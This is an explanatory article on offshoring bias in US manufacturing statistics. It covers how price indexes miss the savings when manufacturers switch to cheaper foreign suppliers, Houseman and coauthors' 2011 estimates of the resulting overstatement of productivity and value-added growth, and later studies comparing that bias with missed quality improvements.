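# Offshoring bias in US manufacturing statistics: the argument of Susan Houseman and her coauthors

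## What is offshoring bias, and why do price indexes miss the savings?

Offshoring bias is an error in economic statistics that makes an industry's output and productivity appear to grow faster than they do. It arises when businesses replace domestic goods or services with cheaper imports (offshoring) and official price data miss the saving. Susan Houseman, Christopher Kurz, Paul Lengermann and Benjamin Mandel argued in *Offshoring Bias in U.S. Manufacturing* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2011) that US price indexes generally fail to record the drop in price when a manufacturer switches to a low-cost supplier in China or another developing country. They estimated that official figures therefore overstated annual growth in manufacturing's real value added by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points between 1997 and 2007.

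Over that decade US manufacturing lost about 3.5 million jobs, a fifth of its workforce, while its measured output grew 3 percent a year, nearly as fast as output in private industry as a whole. In the 2010 working-paper version of the article, Houseman, Kurz and colleagues noted that rapid productivity growth reconciles the two figures, so an error in measured productivity also matters to the debate over why those jobs were lost.

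### A factory that changes suppliers

A hypothetical factory buys 100 parts at $6 each and sells 100 units at $10 each, so its output is worth $1,000. The parts are intermediate inputs, which are the materials, components, energy and services that a producer buys and uses up in production. The factory's value added, or contribution to GDP, is its $1,000 output minus the $600 cost of the parts, which is $400.

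To measure quantities rather than spending, statisticians divide dollar figures by a price index, or deflator, which measures average price change. Real value added is output minus intermediate inputs, with both adjusted this way. Two measures of productivity depend on the same adjustment, as Houseman (2011) explains in *Offshoring and Import Price Measurement*. Labor productivity is output per hour worked, and a single industry's output here usually means its real value added. Multifactor productivity is the growth in output that growth in labor, capital and intermediate inputs does not account for.

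Now the factory drops its domestic supplier and imports identical parts at $3. It still uses 100 parts, with the same workers and machines, and still makes 100 units. A correct deflator would show the price of parts falling by half. Dividing the new $300 bill by 0.5 gives $600 of real inputs, as before, and real value added stays at $400. If the price index records no change, the $300 bill is not adjusted, so measured real inputs fall from $600 to $300 and measured real value added rises from $400 to $700, though production has not changed.

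Both productivity measures rise with it. If the factory uses 20 hours of labor, value added per hour rises from $20 to $35. Multifactor productivity rises because the same output seems to come from half the parts. Parts made up 60 percent of the factory's costs at the start, so a 50 percent cut in their quantity that never happened is counted as roughly 30 percent growth in multifactor productivity.

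The $300 saving is real income. The factory can pay it out in profits or wages or pass it on in lower prices, and value added in current dollars correctly stands at $700. But the saving is a gain from trade rather than productivity, because the factory is paying less for the same thing, not making more with the same resources. Houseman and colleagues point to related work by Robert Feenstra, Benjamin Mandel, Marshall Reinsdorf and Matthew Slaughter, who found that official measures counted unrecorded improvements in the terms of trade (the price of a country's exports relative to its imports) as productivity gains.

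Even with perfect price data, offshoring would still raise the official labor productivity series for manufacturing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the series, subtracts from manufacturing output the parts that US manufacturers buy from each other, but not the parts they import. When the factory's old supplier closes, the supplier's hours drop out of the sector's total while the sector's output stays at $1,000, so output per hour rises automatically.

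### How the official indexes follow prices

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures import prices and domestic producers' prices in separate surveys. For imports, it draws a sample of firms from customs records, with large importers more likely to be selected. A BLS field economist interviews each firm, chooses specific items to track, and records the details that affect each item's price, including its size, composition, country of origin, and terms of sale. The firm then reports the price of each item every month for about five years, until a new sample replaces it, according to the bureau's *International Price Program* handbook. In the years that Houseman and her coauthors studied, the import survey covered around 20,000 items. For domestic production, the Producer Price Index tracks the prices that a sample of US producers receive for their own products.

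Both indexes average the month-to-month price changes of individual items, so they don't measure how high prices are. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns in its handbook on the *International Price Program* against using the import index to compare price levels between countries. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles GDP, combines the two indexes into a deflator for each industry's intermediate inputs. Because the BEA does not know which industries buy the imported version of a part, it assumes that every industry imports the same fraction of its supply of that part as the economy as a whole does.

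A newly sampled item has no earlier price to compare with, so it does not affect the index in its first month. When one item replaces another and BLS cannot put a value on the differences between them, it "links in" the new item. It ignores the gap between the two prices and assumes that the new item's price moved in line with the average for the items already in the sample.

The price indexes miss the invented factory's entire saving. The domestic part costs $6 in both months, so the producer index shows no change. The imported part costs $3 in both months, so the import index shows no change either, and any weighted average of the two changes is also zero. But the average price the factory pays falls from $6 to $3 because it switches from the domestic part to the imported one, and neither index measures the price difference between them.

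Bringing new products and suppliers into the sample faster, a common proposal for better price statistics, would not solve this problem. Even if BLS sampled the imported part on the day of its first shipment, the first observation would be $3, and the $6 part it should be compared with would be in a different survey. Houseman describes a case in which the import index would record the whole saving. The foreign supplier would have to enter the US market at about the domestic price, join the sample at once, and then win customers by cutting its price. More often, a foreign supplier enters with a low price and gains market share slowly, as buyers learn that it is reliable and their old contracts run out. Its share can keep growing for years with no price change for any survey to record.

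Data from the import survey fit that account. In *Lost in Transit*, Nakamura and Steinsson (2009) found that 40 percent of products in the import and export samples dropped out before their price changed even once, and 70 percent after two or fewer changes. Because so few price changes occur while a product is in the sample, much of the fall in what buyers pay has to happen when one product replaces another, and linking removes those changes from the index.

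Switches between two foreign suppliers are a partial exception, because the import survey questions the buyer. If an importer moves its orders from Japan to China and confirms that the item is identical, BLS can continue the old series and record the price drop. If the manufacturer changes importers at the same time, the index misses the drop. The economists Erwin Diewert and Alice Nakamura named the wider error "sourcing substitution bias". It covers switches among foreign countries as well as from domestic to foreign suppliers.

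The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since changed its method for homogeneous products, calculating average prices per unit from customs records instead of tracking individual items (BLS 2025). Based on 2022 figures, these records cover 39 percent of imports by value. The averages can capture a switch from one foreign supplier to a cheaper one if both suppliers' goods are in the same product group, but they miss a switch from a US supplier to a foreign one because the US supplier's price never enters an import index.

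### The parallel with discount stores

Economists had already found this problem in consumer prices, where they call it outlet substitution bias. The Consumer Price Index follows the price of a given product at a given shop. When a Wal-Mart opens and shoppers move there, the index tracks price changes within each shop but leaves out the price difference between them that led the shoppers to move.

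Houseman worked through the comparison in *Outsourcing and Offshoring* (2008). Giving discount stores more weight as they grow does not capture the savings, because new weights apply only to price changes already in the index, and the drop in price from switching stores was never measured. Giving imports more weight in an input deflator fails for the same reason. The method also implicitly assumes that a lower price means an inferior product, so in the factory example the statistics count each $3 part as half a part.

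Some cheap goods are worse, so BLS compares only identical items to avoid mistaking a fall in quality for a fall in price. But if price gaps reflected only quality, buyers would gain nothing by switching, and it would be hard to explain why discount chains and Chinese suppliers grew so fast. The official method counts the saving from switching as zero, although the true saving lies somewhere between zero and the full price gap.

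### A formula for the error

Diewert and Nakamura worked out the size of the error in a paper in the Upjohn Institute's *Measurement Issues Arising From the Growth of Globalization* (2010). In the notation that Houseman and her coauthors adopted, the true change in the price of an input is

Pₜ / Pₜ₋₁ = (1 + i) − (1 + i)(sₜ − sₜ₋₁)d

Here P is the average price buyers pay per unit of the input, across all suppliers, in period t and the period before, and i is the rate at which the high-cost supplier raises its price. The low-cost supplier's share of the quantity bought is s, so sₜ − sₜ₋₁ is the share it has gained. The import discount, d, is the percentage by which the low-cost supplier's price is below the high-cost supplier's.

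The official index shows the first term, 1 + i, and everything after the minus sign is the bias. The bias grows with the discount and with the share of purchases that shifts to the new supplier, and it is zero if either is zero. For the invented factory, i is 0, the share goes from 0 to 1 and d is 0.5, so the price ratio is 0.5, which matches the fall from $6 to $3.

The formula assumes that the two suppliers' products are of equal quality, since an average price means little if the units differ. If the imported part is worse, some of d is a quality difference and the formula overstates the bias. The formula also assumes that both suppliers' prices rise at the same rate i, which isolates the gap in price levels from any difference in inflation. Diewert and Nakamura derived the result for a buyer who starts with no purchases from the cheaper supplier, and it is exact in that case. If the buyer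 already buys some units from the cheaper supplier, the average price starts out lower, and the true percentage fall is slightly larger than the formula gives.

Houseman and colleagues illustrate the correction with farm, construction and mining machinery in 2006. The official deflator for that category rose 3.5 percent, while developing countries' share of supply grew by almost 3.5 percentage points, at a discount of roughly 40 percent. The bias is therefore 1.035 × 0.035 × 0.4, or about 1.4 percentage points, and correcting for it lowers measured inflation from 3.5 percent to about 2.1 percent. The result depends heavily on the discount, which is not adjusted for quality. If half of the 40 percent gap reflected inferior machinery, the correction would shrink to about 0.7 percentage point.

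### Where the idea came from

Doubts about the manufacturing figures go back at least to 1988, when the economist Lawrence Mishel complained that the government was adjusting manufacturers' inputs for price changes without using import prices. BEA later began to deflate imported and domestic inputs separately, which dealt with Mishel's objection. But the two price indexes still missed the savings when a manufacturer switched from a domestic supplier to a cheaper foreign one.

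The gap reached a wide audience in June 2007 through a *Business Week* cover story, *The Real Cost of Offshoring*, by the magazine's economist Michael Mandel (not Benjamin Mandel, who coauthored the 2011 article). He argued that offshoring was creating "phantom GDP", recorded growth with no domestic production behind it. The trade magazine Pharma Manufacturing, in *Offshoring Hurts the Economy* (2007), reported his figure as $66 billion since 2003.

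The usual formula for GDP adds up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracts imports. Suppose households buy everything the invented factory makes, and its old supplier made the parts entirely in the United States. Before the switch, this chain of production adds $1,000 to real GDP. Afterwards it should add $400, because $600 of real imports must be subtracted. If the price index misses the price drop, only $300 is subtracted and GDP comes out at $700, which is $300 too high.

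J. Steven Landefeld, then the director of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), told BusinessWeek, "There's something real here, but we don't know how much." The agency conceded less in its written reply. It said that import indexes are not meant to compare foreign prices with domestic ones, that its chained GDP measures, which update their weights each period, already allow for much of the substitution, and that errors in measuring domestic production probably offset the rest. The chaining argument is weak for the same reason that reweighting fails with discount stores. The errors could offset each other, because buyers also switch to cheaper domestic suppliers and the producer price index misses those savings too, which understates domestic output. But BEA did not measure this offset, and argued instead that its critics had not shown the import error to be larger.

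Mandel returned to the subject in *Business Week* in 2009. Houseman had come to it through outsourced labor. In a 2007 paper she observed that a manufacturer that cuts its employees' wages does not change its measured productivity, but one that hires a contractor to do the same work for less appears to become more productive. This happens because the labor is now a purchased service, and no index compares the contractor's price with the employees' wages. Her 2008 paper extended the argument to imported goods. It also took up a proposal by William Alterman of BLS for a new index that would survey the buyers of inputs, who know what they paid before and after switching suppliers.

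Researchers from these lines of work met in Washington on November 6 and 7, 2009, at a conference on measuring globalization that the Upjohn Institute, Houseman's employer, ran with the National Academy of Public Administration. BEA, whose statistics were under criticism, helped pay for it. Michael Mandel attended, and Alterman presented the plan for a buyers' index. In their paper in the Upjohn Institute volume, Diewert and Nakamura supported the plan but warned that asking buyers would not be enough unless BLS also compared the first price under a new contract with the last price under the old one. Houseman, Kurz, Lengermann and Benjamin Mandel presented an early version of their study in the same session as Alterman. Nakamura, Diewert and colleagues (2015), in *Sourcing Substitution and Related Price Index Biases*, credit the resulting article with the first empirical results on the bias.

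## How did the authors estimate the bias, and how large was it?

To estimate the bias with Diewert and Nakamura's formula, Houseman and her coauthors needed to know, for each material that manufacturers buy, the share of supply that had moved to cheaper foreign sellers and the import discount. They could estimate the share reasonably well from official statistics. They had no direct measure of the discount, so they tried four ways of inferring it, and most of the width of their final range comes from the differences among the four.

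Houseman, Kurz and colleagues published a first version of the calculation in *Offshoring and the State of American Manufacturing* in June 2010. A longer Federal Reserve paper followed in September, with more detail on the method and more sets of results.

### The shift to foreign suppliers

Imports made up just under 17 percent of the materials that US manufacturers used in 1997 and 25 percent in 2007. The authors sorted the supplying countries by income per person in 2008. They classed countries below 20 percent of the US level as developing, those at two-thirds or more as advanced, and the rest as intermediate. They made a few exceptions, such as putting the Middle Eastern oil producers in the intermediate group. Half of the growth in imported materials came from developing countries, much of it from China, and about a third came from intermediate countries such as Mexico.

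These gains mostly displaced US suppliers. Houseman and colleagues compared domestic and foreign sources product by product and found no large net change in the share of inputs from advanced foreign countries, while the domestic share fell about as much as the developing and intermediate share rose. According to a conference report that the Upjohn Institute helped produce, the import share of US consumption rose in every manufacturing industry, and by more than 10 percentage points in apparel, textiles, machinery, computers, electrical equipment, motor vehicles and furniture.

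The official price index for imported materials rose faster than the index for domestic materials, especially after 2002, when imports from China grew rapidly. If manufacturers were buying more imports because imports were getting cheaper, import prices should have risen more slowly than domestic ones. Houseman noted that measurable differences in the mix of products explain only part of this pattern. The pattern suggests that the indexes missed a price drop but doesn't prove it, since buyers may have been slow to respond to a price gap that had opened years before.

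### How much cheaper were the foreign suppliers?

The import survey and the producer survey sample different products, so nobody could use them to compare the price of a Chinese part with that of the American part it replaced. The import survey does allow price comparisons among foreign countries, so the authors measured how much lower prices were from developing and intermediate countries than from advanced ones. They then assumed that US suppliers charged about as much as those in other advanced countries.

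Their simplest measure compared the prices of items that shared a ten-digit customs code, a unit of sale and a month, using survey records from September 1993 to May 2007. Goods from developing countries were on average 63 percent cheaper than goods from advanced countries, and goods from intermediate countries were 58 percent cheaper, though even a ten-digit code can cover very different versions of a product.

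A narrower comparison covered items bought by the same importing firm. The survey data contained 9,676 cases in which a firm already in the sample added a new item within a product code. In 7,609 of these, the new item came from a country the firm already bought from and cost only 2 to 4 percent more on average than the firm's existing items. The other 2,067 items came from a new country, but 42 percent of these switches stayed within one income group, such as from one developing country to another. When a firm that bought from an advanced country added a new one, the new item was on average 44 percent cheaper if it came from a developing country and 28 percent cheaper if it came from an intermediate country.

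Comparing prices within firms shrank the discount much more for some countries than for others. China's fell from 75 to 62 percent, but Mexico's fell from 54 to 15 percent, so most of the raw Mexican gap probably came from differences in what firms were buying. Even the within-firm comparison shows only that a firm bought something in the same product code from somewhere new, and that item could still differ from the one it seemed to replace.

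The authors also tried to remove quality differences with a statistical model, building on earlier work by Benjamin Mandel. The largest sellers of a product tend to be the cheapest when all versions are much alike, but they can also be expensive when quality varies widely. Mandel used this relationship between size and price to estimate how much quality can vary within each product. The authors then estimated how much of the price gap between countries was associated with this potential for quality variation, and subtracted it. The remaining discounts were 25 percent for developing countries and 14 percent for intermediate ones.

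This adjustment may go too far. It implies that Mexican auto parts cost 60 percent more than comparable parts from advanced countries, while industry accounts put them 20 to 30 percent below US prices. It also relies on the assumption that a product's quality is unrelated to its price per unit of quality. The authors made this assumption because no reliable data could settle the matter.

The authors used case studies and press reports as an outside check. David Byrne, Brian Kovak and Ryan Michaels found that semiconductor wafers with identical specifications cost about 40 percent less from China than from US foundries, and about 25 percent less from Singapore. Thomas Klier and James Rubenstein estimated that aluminum wheels cost 19 percent less to make in Mexico than in the United States. For manufactured goods in general, a 2004 *Business Week* article reported Chinese prices 30 to 50 percent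 below American ones. The wafer study is the best evidence because it compares matching products and uses actual US prices, but it covers only one product. Press reports cover more products but probably favor striking cases.

### From prices to productivity

The authors measured multifactor productivity by growth accounting, which subtracts a weighted sum of the growth in inputs from the growth in output:

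A = Q − (w₁L + w₂K + w₃E + w₄S + w₅D + w₆F)

Each capital letter stands for an annual growth rate, adjusted for price changes where the item is measured in dollars. A is multifactor productivity, Q output, L labor, K capital, E energy, S purchased services, D domestic materials and F imported materials. The weights w₁ to w₆ are each input's share of total costs. Because A is a remainder, any growth in materials that the statistics miss is counted as productivity growth.

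Manufacturing output, measured as everything manufacturers ship before subtracting inputs, grew 1.18 percent a year from 1997 to 2007, while multifactor productivity grew 1.30 percent. Productivity grew faster than output because manufacturers used less labor, which reduced output growth by 0.53 percentage point a year, and less domestic material, which reduced it by 0.19 point. Imported materials added 0.28 point, more than any other input and about twice as much as capital.

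The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimated much higher multifactor productivity growth over the same decade, 2.2 percent a year. Houseman and colleagues attributed roughly a third of the difference to more recent source data in the BLS series and most of the rest to differences in method, including their own adjustment for changes in the makeup of the workforce.

To correct for offshoring, they lowered the price index for each manufactured material with Diewert and Nakamura's formula, recalculated the quantity of materials, and left the other inputs unchanged. The formula requires shares of physical quantity, but the available data are in dollars, and a dollar buys more units from a cheaper supplier. If a tenth of spending goes to a supplier that charges half price, that supplier provides about 18 percent of the units. A larger assumed discount therefore raises both the saving on each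 unit and the estimated number of units that shifted to the cheaper supplier.

If the raw price gaps are used as the discount, the correction cuts the decade's rise in materials prices from 20 percent to 11 percent. With spending unchanged, a price level of 111 instead of 120 means manufacturers used about 8 percent more material in 2007 than the statistics showed. The June 2010 paper wrongly inferred that they had used twice the reported amount.

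### The results

The formula applies the domestic supplier's inflation rate to imports as well, so using it on the official figures would both replace the official import price indexes with domestic ones and subtract the discount. Only the second change corrects for offshoring bias. The authors therefore first ran the calculation with domestic price indexes for all materials and no discount, and used that result as the baseline for measuring the bias.

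That intermediate step lowers multifactor productivity growth from 1.30 to 1.23 percent. Nearly all of the drop comes from semiconductors. Official prices for imported chips fell more slowly than prices for domestic chips, apparently because the agencies adjusted the two inconsistently for quality improvements. This is probably also an error, but it is unrelated to switching suppliers. Measured from the official figures, the bias in value added growth would be 0.4 to 0.7 percentage point a year instead of 0.2 to 0.5.

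The table gives average annual growth in US manufacturing from 1997 to 2007, in percent. In each pair of discounts, the first is for developing countries and the second is for intermediate ones. The survey-based pairs are averages because the authors applied a separate discount to each product group.

| Calculation | Multifactor productivity | Real value added | Real value added without the computer industry |
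|---|---|---|---|
| Official price indexes | 1.30 | 3.04 | 0.94 |
| Domestic price indexes for all materials | 1.23 | 2.82 | 0.86 |
| Raw price gaps (63%, 58%) | 1.05 | 2.31 | 0.44 |
| Importers adding a country (44%, 28%) | 1.12 | 2.50 | 0.59 |
| Case studies, high (50%, 30%) | 1.08 | 2.39 | 0.48 |
| Case studies, low (30%, 15%) | 1.16 | 2.61 | 0.68 |
| Quality-adjusted model (25%, 14%) | about 1.17 | 2.65 | 0.75 |

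The last row comes from the September 2010 paper and the others from Houseman and colleagues' June paper. The correction lowers multifactor productivity growth by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. The smaller figure is about what growth in the capital stock contributed to output each year. The correction lowers value-added growth more, by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, because value added is only part of output, so the same error in materials is a larger share of it.

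In the official figures, the computer industry accounted for only about a tenth of manufacturing's value added in current dollars, but Houseman and colleagues found that it produced nearly two-thirds of the sector's real value added growth. The industry's real value added grew about 23 percent a year. Much of that growth reflects how statisticians account for better products. When a new computer is faster at the same price, the price index falls and measured output rises. In the rest of manufacturing, real value added grew 0.94 percent a year, less than a third of the rate for manufacturing as a whole.

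Correcting for offshoring bias removes at most 7 percent of value added growth in computers. The correction matters far more elsewhere in manufacturing, where there was little growth. Real value added in nondurable goods, such as food, clothing and chemicals, was nearly flat in the official figures and shrinks under all four discounts in the June paper. Value added grew faster in private services than in manufacturing, and the correction widens that gap from three-quarters of a percentage point a year to between 1 and 1¼ points.

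In the abstract of their 2011 article, Houseman and colleagues state that the bias may account for "a fifth to a half" of value added growth outside the computer industry. That range matches the June 2010 results, in which growth falls from 0.86 percent to between 0.44 and 0.68, a cut of 21 to 49 percent. With the quality-adjusted discount in the September paper, growth falls only to 0.75 percent, a cut of 13 percent. The abstract's range omits this estimate, their most cautious, so "an eighth to a half" would describe their evidence better.

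### Weak points in the estimate

The most obvious objection is that lower quality explains part of the discounts, which would make the estimated bias too large. The authors replied that substantial price gaps remained however they narrowed the comparison, and that product differences were unlikely to explain gaps so large and lasting. They also found that countries with larger discounts gained more market share. This is good evidence that some of the saving was real, but it doesn't show how much. Using quality-adjusted discounts instead of the raw price gaps cuts the estimated bias in value added growth by two-thirds. The raw gaps are best treated as an upper limit, because the authors' comparison within firms shows that they partly reflect differences in what firms were buying.

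The September paper gives four versions of the within-firm estimate, which differ in how they treat extreme values and cases where the new country was more expensive. One version has the further problem that it excludes the more expensive cases, which necessarily makes the average saving larger. Across the four versions, the cut in value added growth outside computers ranges from 30 to 48 percent.

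Using other advanced countries in place of the United States could make the estimate too high or too low. If US suppliers were cheaper than Japanese or German ones, manufacturers saved less by leaving them than the authors assumed, and if US suppliers were more expensive, manufacturers saved more. To support their choice, the authors cited industry estimates that labor costs, adjusted for productivity, were 58 to 72 percent lower in China than in the United States between 2002 and 2009. The wafer and wheel studies, which use American prices or costs, also found savings, though smaller than the raw gaps. Leaving out freight and tariffs pushes the estimate up. The import survey generally records prices at the foreign port, before either is added, so a manufacturer that replaces a local supplier with a foreign one saves less than those prices suggest.

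The authors also had to rely on the Bureau of Economic Analysis's (BEA's) assumption that every industry imports the same fraction of its supply of a given material. In *Evaluating Estimates of Materials Offshoring from U.S. Manufacturing*, Feenstra and Jensen (2012) directly measured each industry's imported materials for 1997 and compared the results with those from BEA's method. The two sets of import shares had a correlation of 0.68, or 0.87 when larger industries counted for more, and many shares differed by at least 10 percentage points.

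Errors of that size make the figures for individual industries unreliable. Some of the errors cancel out for manufacturing as a whole, because imports wrongly assigned to one manufacturing industry belong to another. But the estimated bias would still be too small if the growth in imports went disproportionately to manufacturers, and too large if it went disproportionately to builders and consumers. Houseman acknowledged the discrepancies and argued that a price index based on a survey of buyers would make the assumption unnecessary.

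Most of the authors' omissions make their estimate too low. They didn't correct the prices of materials from outside manufacturing, such as farm products and minerals, because they had no detailed price data for them. These materials make up about 40 percent of the total. They also left out imported services, a small category for which BLS collected no import prices, and imported machinery and computers that businesses use as capital equipment. Developing countries gained a large share of the equipment market in the 2000s. If price indexes also missed the savings from that shift, the statistics understate the growth of capital and further overstate multifactor productivity. The June paper extended this point to value added, but Houseman and colleagues correctly dropped that extension in September, because the calculation of value added doesn't subtract capital equipment.

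### Switches between foreign suppliers

In a separate calculation, Houseman and colleagues corrected the import price index for switches from expensive foreign suppliers to cheaper ones and left domestic prices unchanged. The right baseline for this calculation is the official 1.30 percent, because it keeps the import indexes that the main correction replaces.

The size of the estimated bias depends almost entirely on the discount used. Raw price gaps lower multifactor productivity growth from 1.30 to 1.02 percent a year, a larger drop than in any version of the main estimate, while quality-adjusted discounts hardly change it. The authors called these results less conclusive than those for offshoring. Apart from quality differences, the larger drop is likely overstated because the import survey already records some of these switches. The two corrections also cannot simply be added together,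 because one adjusts the import price indexes and the other discards them.

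## Have later studies confirmed the bias?

Later research supports the claim that US statistics missed savings from offshoring, and suggests the error was near the lower end of the 2011 estimates. But newer work has found a larger error in the opposite direction. Price indexes also seem to miss quality improvements in manufactured goods, which would make official productivity growth too low. The evidence for both errors comes largely from one comparison, between the prices consumers pay and the prices producers and importers report.

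### A check against consumer prices

The 2011 estimates depended on an assumed import discount. In *Offshoring, Sourcing Substitution Bias and the Measurement of US Import Prices*, Reinsdorf and Yuskavage (2014) looked for the missing savings in consumer prices instead. The Consumer Price Index (CPI) tracks what shoppers pay for an item regardless of where it comes from. If a shop replaces American toasters with similar Chinese ones and charges less, the CPI can record the drop, but the producer and import indexes miss it.

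The authors identified 458 imported products that households buy, which made up about a fifth of consumer spending on goods other than energy. They combined the import and producer price indexes for these products, weighting each by its share of US supply, and compared the result with the CPI from 1997 to 2007. For durable goods, such as cars and electronics, the combined index rose 2 points a year faster than the CPI. For apparel and textiles the gap was 1.5 points, and for food and drink, where few buyers changed suppliers, it was zero.

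Reinsdorf and Yuskavage used earlier research to estimate how much of each gap had other causes, and subtracted that amount. Import prices exclude tariffs, so falling tariffs lowered consumer prices without lowering the import index. The CPI also averages many price changes with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result than an arithmetic mean. If one price doubles and another halves, the arithmetic mean shows a 25 percent increase and the geometric mean shows no change. Finally, the CPI adjusts more fully for quality improvements in computers and some other durable goods. The table shows the calculation in percentage points a year.

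| | Durable goods | Apparel and textiles |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the combined index and the CPI | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Falling tariffs | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Averaging formula | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Quality adjustment in the CPI | −0.3 | none |
| Estimated bias | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Upper limit implied by trade data | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The upper limit comes from a separate calculation, based on the growth in low-cost countries' share of US supply and an assumed discount of 50 percent. The estimate of 1.2 points for durable goods exceeds this limit, so supplier switching probably cannot explain all of it. The authors suggested that quality might account for 0.5 point of the original gap rather than 0.3, which would lower the estimate to 1.0. *Offshoring, Sourcing Substitution Bias, and the Measurement of Growth*, the version later published in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, gives the 1.0 figure.

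The apparel estimate is less secure because it depends on a 0.8-point allowance for the averaging formula, which lies between earlier findings of 0.3 point for import prices and 1.4 points for consumer prices. The bias would be 1.1 points with the lower figure and would disappear with the higher one.

Other choices probably make the estimates too low. Shops and wholesalers keep some of the saving, so that part never reaches consumer prices. Reinsdorf and Yuskavage also assumed that the producer index was as biased as the import index. If the producer index were accurate, the import index would have to account for the whole gap, and its bias for durable goods would be more than twice as large.

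The authors calculated the effect on GDP growth by multiplying each bias by the affected imports' share of GDP. Durable imports other than capital equipment were 5 percent of GDP in 2007, so a bias of 1.2 percentage points adds 0.06 percentage point to annual GDP growth. Apparel and textiles add less than 0.01 point. The bias for capital equipment doesn't affect GDP growth because the same import index deflates both the imported machine and the investment in it, so the two errors cancel.

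The errors do not cancel in multifactor productivity, because overstating the price growth of imported machines understates growth in the capital stock. Including capital equipment, durable imports were 10.4 percent of private business's value added. With these imports counted, the bias raises measured multifactor productivity growth in private business by about 0.13 point a year, nearly a tenth of the official 1.5 percent. The published abstract contains a smaller claim, that the bias may account for a tenth of the speedup in productivity growth.

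Reinsdorf and Yuskavage called their result consistent with the lower 2011 estimates for manufacturing, which they gave as 0.14 and 0.18 point. Both are somewhat larger than 0.13, as expected, because manufacturers use more intermediate inputs than other businesses do. But these figures are drops from the official growth rate of 1.30 percent. Measured from the 1.23 percent baseline that isolates offshoring, the drops are only 0.07 and 0.11 point, both smaller than 0.13. The two studies agree on the rough size of the error, but they don't measure the same thing, since the 2011 estimates also leave out capital equipment.

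### Evidence from other methods

Feenstra, Mandel, Reinsdorf and Slaughter dropped the assumption that goods from different countries are equal in quality. As Reinsdorf and Yuskavage describe the method, it treats each country's version of a product as a separate variety and uses buyers' spending to estimate value for money. If a new supplier wins a larger market share than a departing one had, its price must be lower for the quality it offers. The implied price drop depends on how readily buyers switch between varieties. With an average estimate of that readiness, a one-percentage-point gain in market share implies an unrecorded price drop of about 0.26 percent.

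With this method, the four economists found that the index for imports other than petroleum overstated price growth by about 0.6 percentage point a year from 1995 to 2006. The result supports their claim that official statistics count some gains from cheaper imports as productivity. For the same shift toward low-cost countries, it suggests a bias slightly less than half as large as the 50 percent discount does. But some of the 0.6 point comes from having more varieties to choose from rather than paying less for the same part.

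The semiconductor study by Byrne, Kovak and Michaels avoids most of the quality problem because the Chinese and American wafers had identical specifications. It also covers an industrial input, which consumer price data don't include directly because households don't buy wafers.

Fukao and Arai (2013), in *Offshoring Bias in Japan's Manufacturing Sector*, used the same term for a different error, caused by BEA's assumption that import shares are equal across industries. They could test that assumption because Japan's government surveys about 200 trading companies and producer associations on which industries use particular imports. From 1995 to 2008, the assumption would have overstated multifactor productivity growth by a total of 5.3 percent in aircraft and 1.7 percent in integrated circuits, and understated it by 4.3 percent in cellular phones. The aircraft error, the largest of these,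 averages only about 0.4 percentage point a year. The results confirm the warning about figures for individual industries, but they do not test the 2011 estimate for manufacturing as a whole, because Fukao and Arai left the saving from switching suppliers for later work.

### Missed improvements in quality

Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, started with a different question, why official multifactor productivity in US manufacturing had stopped growing. It grew 1.2 percent a year from 1987 to 2009, then fell slightly through 2023, even though manufacturers account for more than two-thirds of corporate research spending and patents.

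A later study compared BEA's index of consumer prices, which relies on the CPI for nearly all goods, with producer and import prices for the same products from 1997 to 2023. Producer and import prices rose faster than the consumer index, by 2.6 percentage points a year for durable goods and 1.1 points for nondurable goods. For televisions, the consumer index fell 15.4 percent a year, while the matching mix of producer and import prices fell 1.7 percent.

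Atalay and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to quality. For products that change quickly, BLS prefers hedonic adjustment, which uses a statistical model to estimate the value of features such as a television's screen size. It uses this method for 36 of the 273 basic items in the CPI, but for only three categories in the producer price index: computers, microprocessors and broadband. If the producer price index does not account for an improvement in quality, it overstates price growth, and official figures then understate growth in real output.

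The effect on productivity is smaller than the price gap, because manufacturers also buy many of these goods. An industry becomes more productive when its selling price rises more slowly than its costs, so the error in its measured productivity growth is

E = cM − P

Here P is how much official figures overstate growth in the industry's selling price, M is how much they overstate growth in the prices of its materials and capital, and c is the share of those inputs in its costs. If P and M are both 2 points and c is one half, E is −1, so official figures understate productivity growth by 1 point a year.

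Atalay and colleagues used BEA's tables of which industries supply which others to estimate that official figures understated manufacturing's multifactor productivity growth by 0.65 point a year from 1997 to 2023. The understatement was 1.38 points in durable goods, 0.35 point in nondurable goods and 5.51 points in the computer industry. Outside manufacturing, where businesses buy many of these goods but do not make them, official figures overstated growth by 0.25 point. In the 2025 version of the paper, they had estimated larger errors of 1.7 points for durable goods and 0.4 point for nondurable goods, and none outside manufacturing.

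The correction raises manufacturing productivity growth for 2009–2023 from about zero to 0.5 percent a year. It does not explain why growth slowed, because the estimated error was slightly larger before 2009 than after.

Atalay and colleagues tried other assumptions, which gave errors for manufacturing of 0.44 to 0.85 point. All these estimates take consumer prices as the standard, and the authors acknowledge that the CPI might exaggerate improvements in electronics. They consider this unlikely because detailed studies of semiconductors, data storage and communications equipment also found that producer indexes missed price declines.

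### Two explanations for one price gap

Missed quality and missed supplier switching can distort the same statistics at the same time. In the formula, missed quality affects both P and M, while a manufacturer's unrecorded saving from a cheaper supplier affects only M. In the example above, if offshoring adds 0.4 point to M, official figures understate productivity growth by 0.8 point instead of 1 point. Atalay and colleagues cite the 2011 estimate of offshoring bias as 0.1 to 0.2 point a year, well below their own estimate of 0.65 point.

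However, subtracting one estimate from the other would not give a reliable net error, because the two research teams explain a similar price gap differently. Reinsdorf and Yuskavage attributed most of the gap in durable goods to supplier switching and only 0.3 to 0.5 point to quality. Atalay and colleagues treated the whole gap as mismeasured prices in the producer and import indexes, with missed quality as the main cause.

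The explanations have opposite implications for productivity. US factories made more than the statistics show if the producer index missed improvements in televisions, but not if televisions became cheaper because retailers switched to low-cost foreign suppliers. Attributing more of the gap to switching therefore lowers the estimate of missing output and suggests that manufacturers had larger unrecorded savings on their own inputs.

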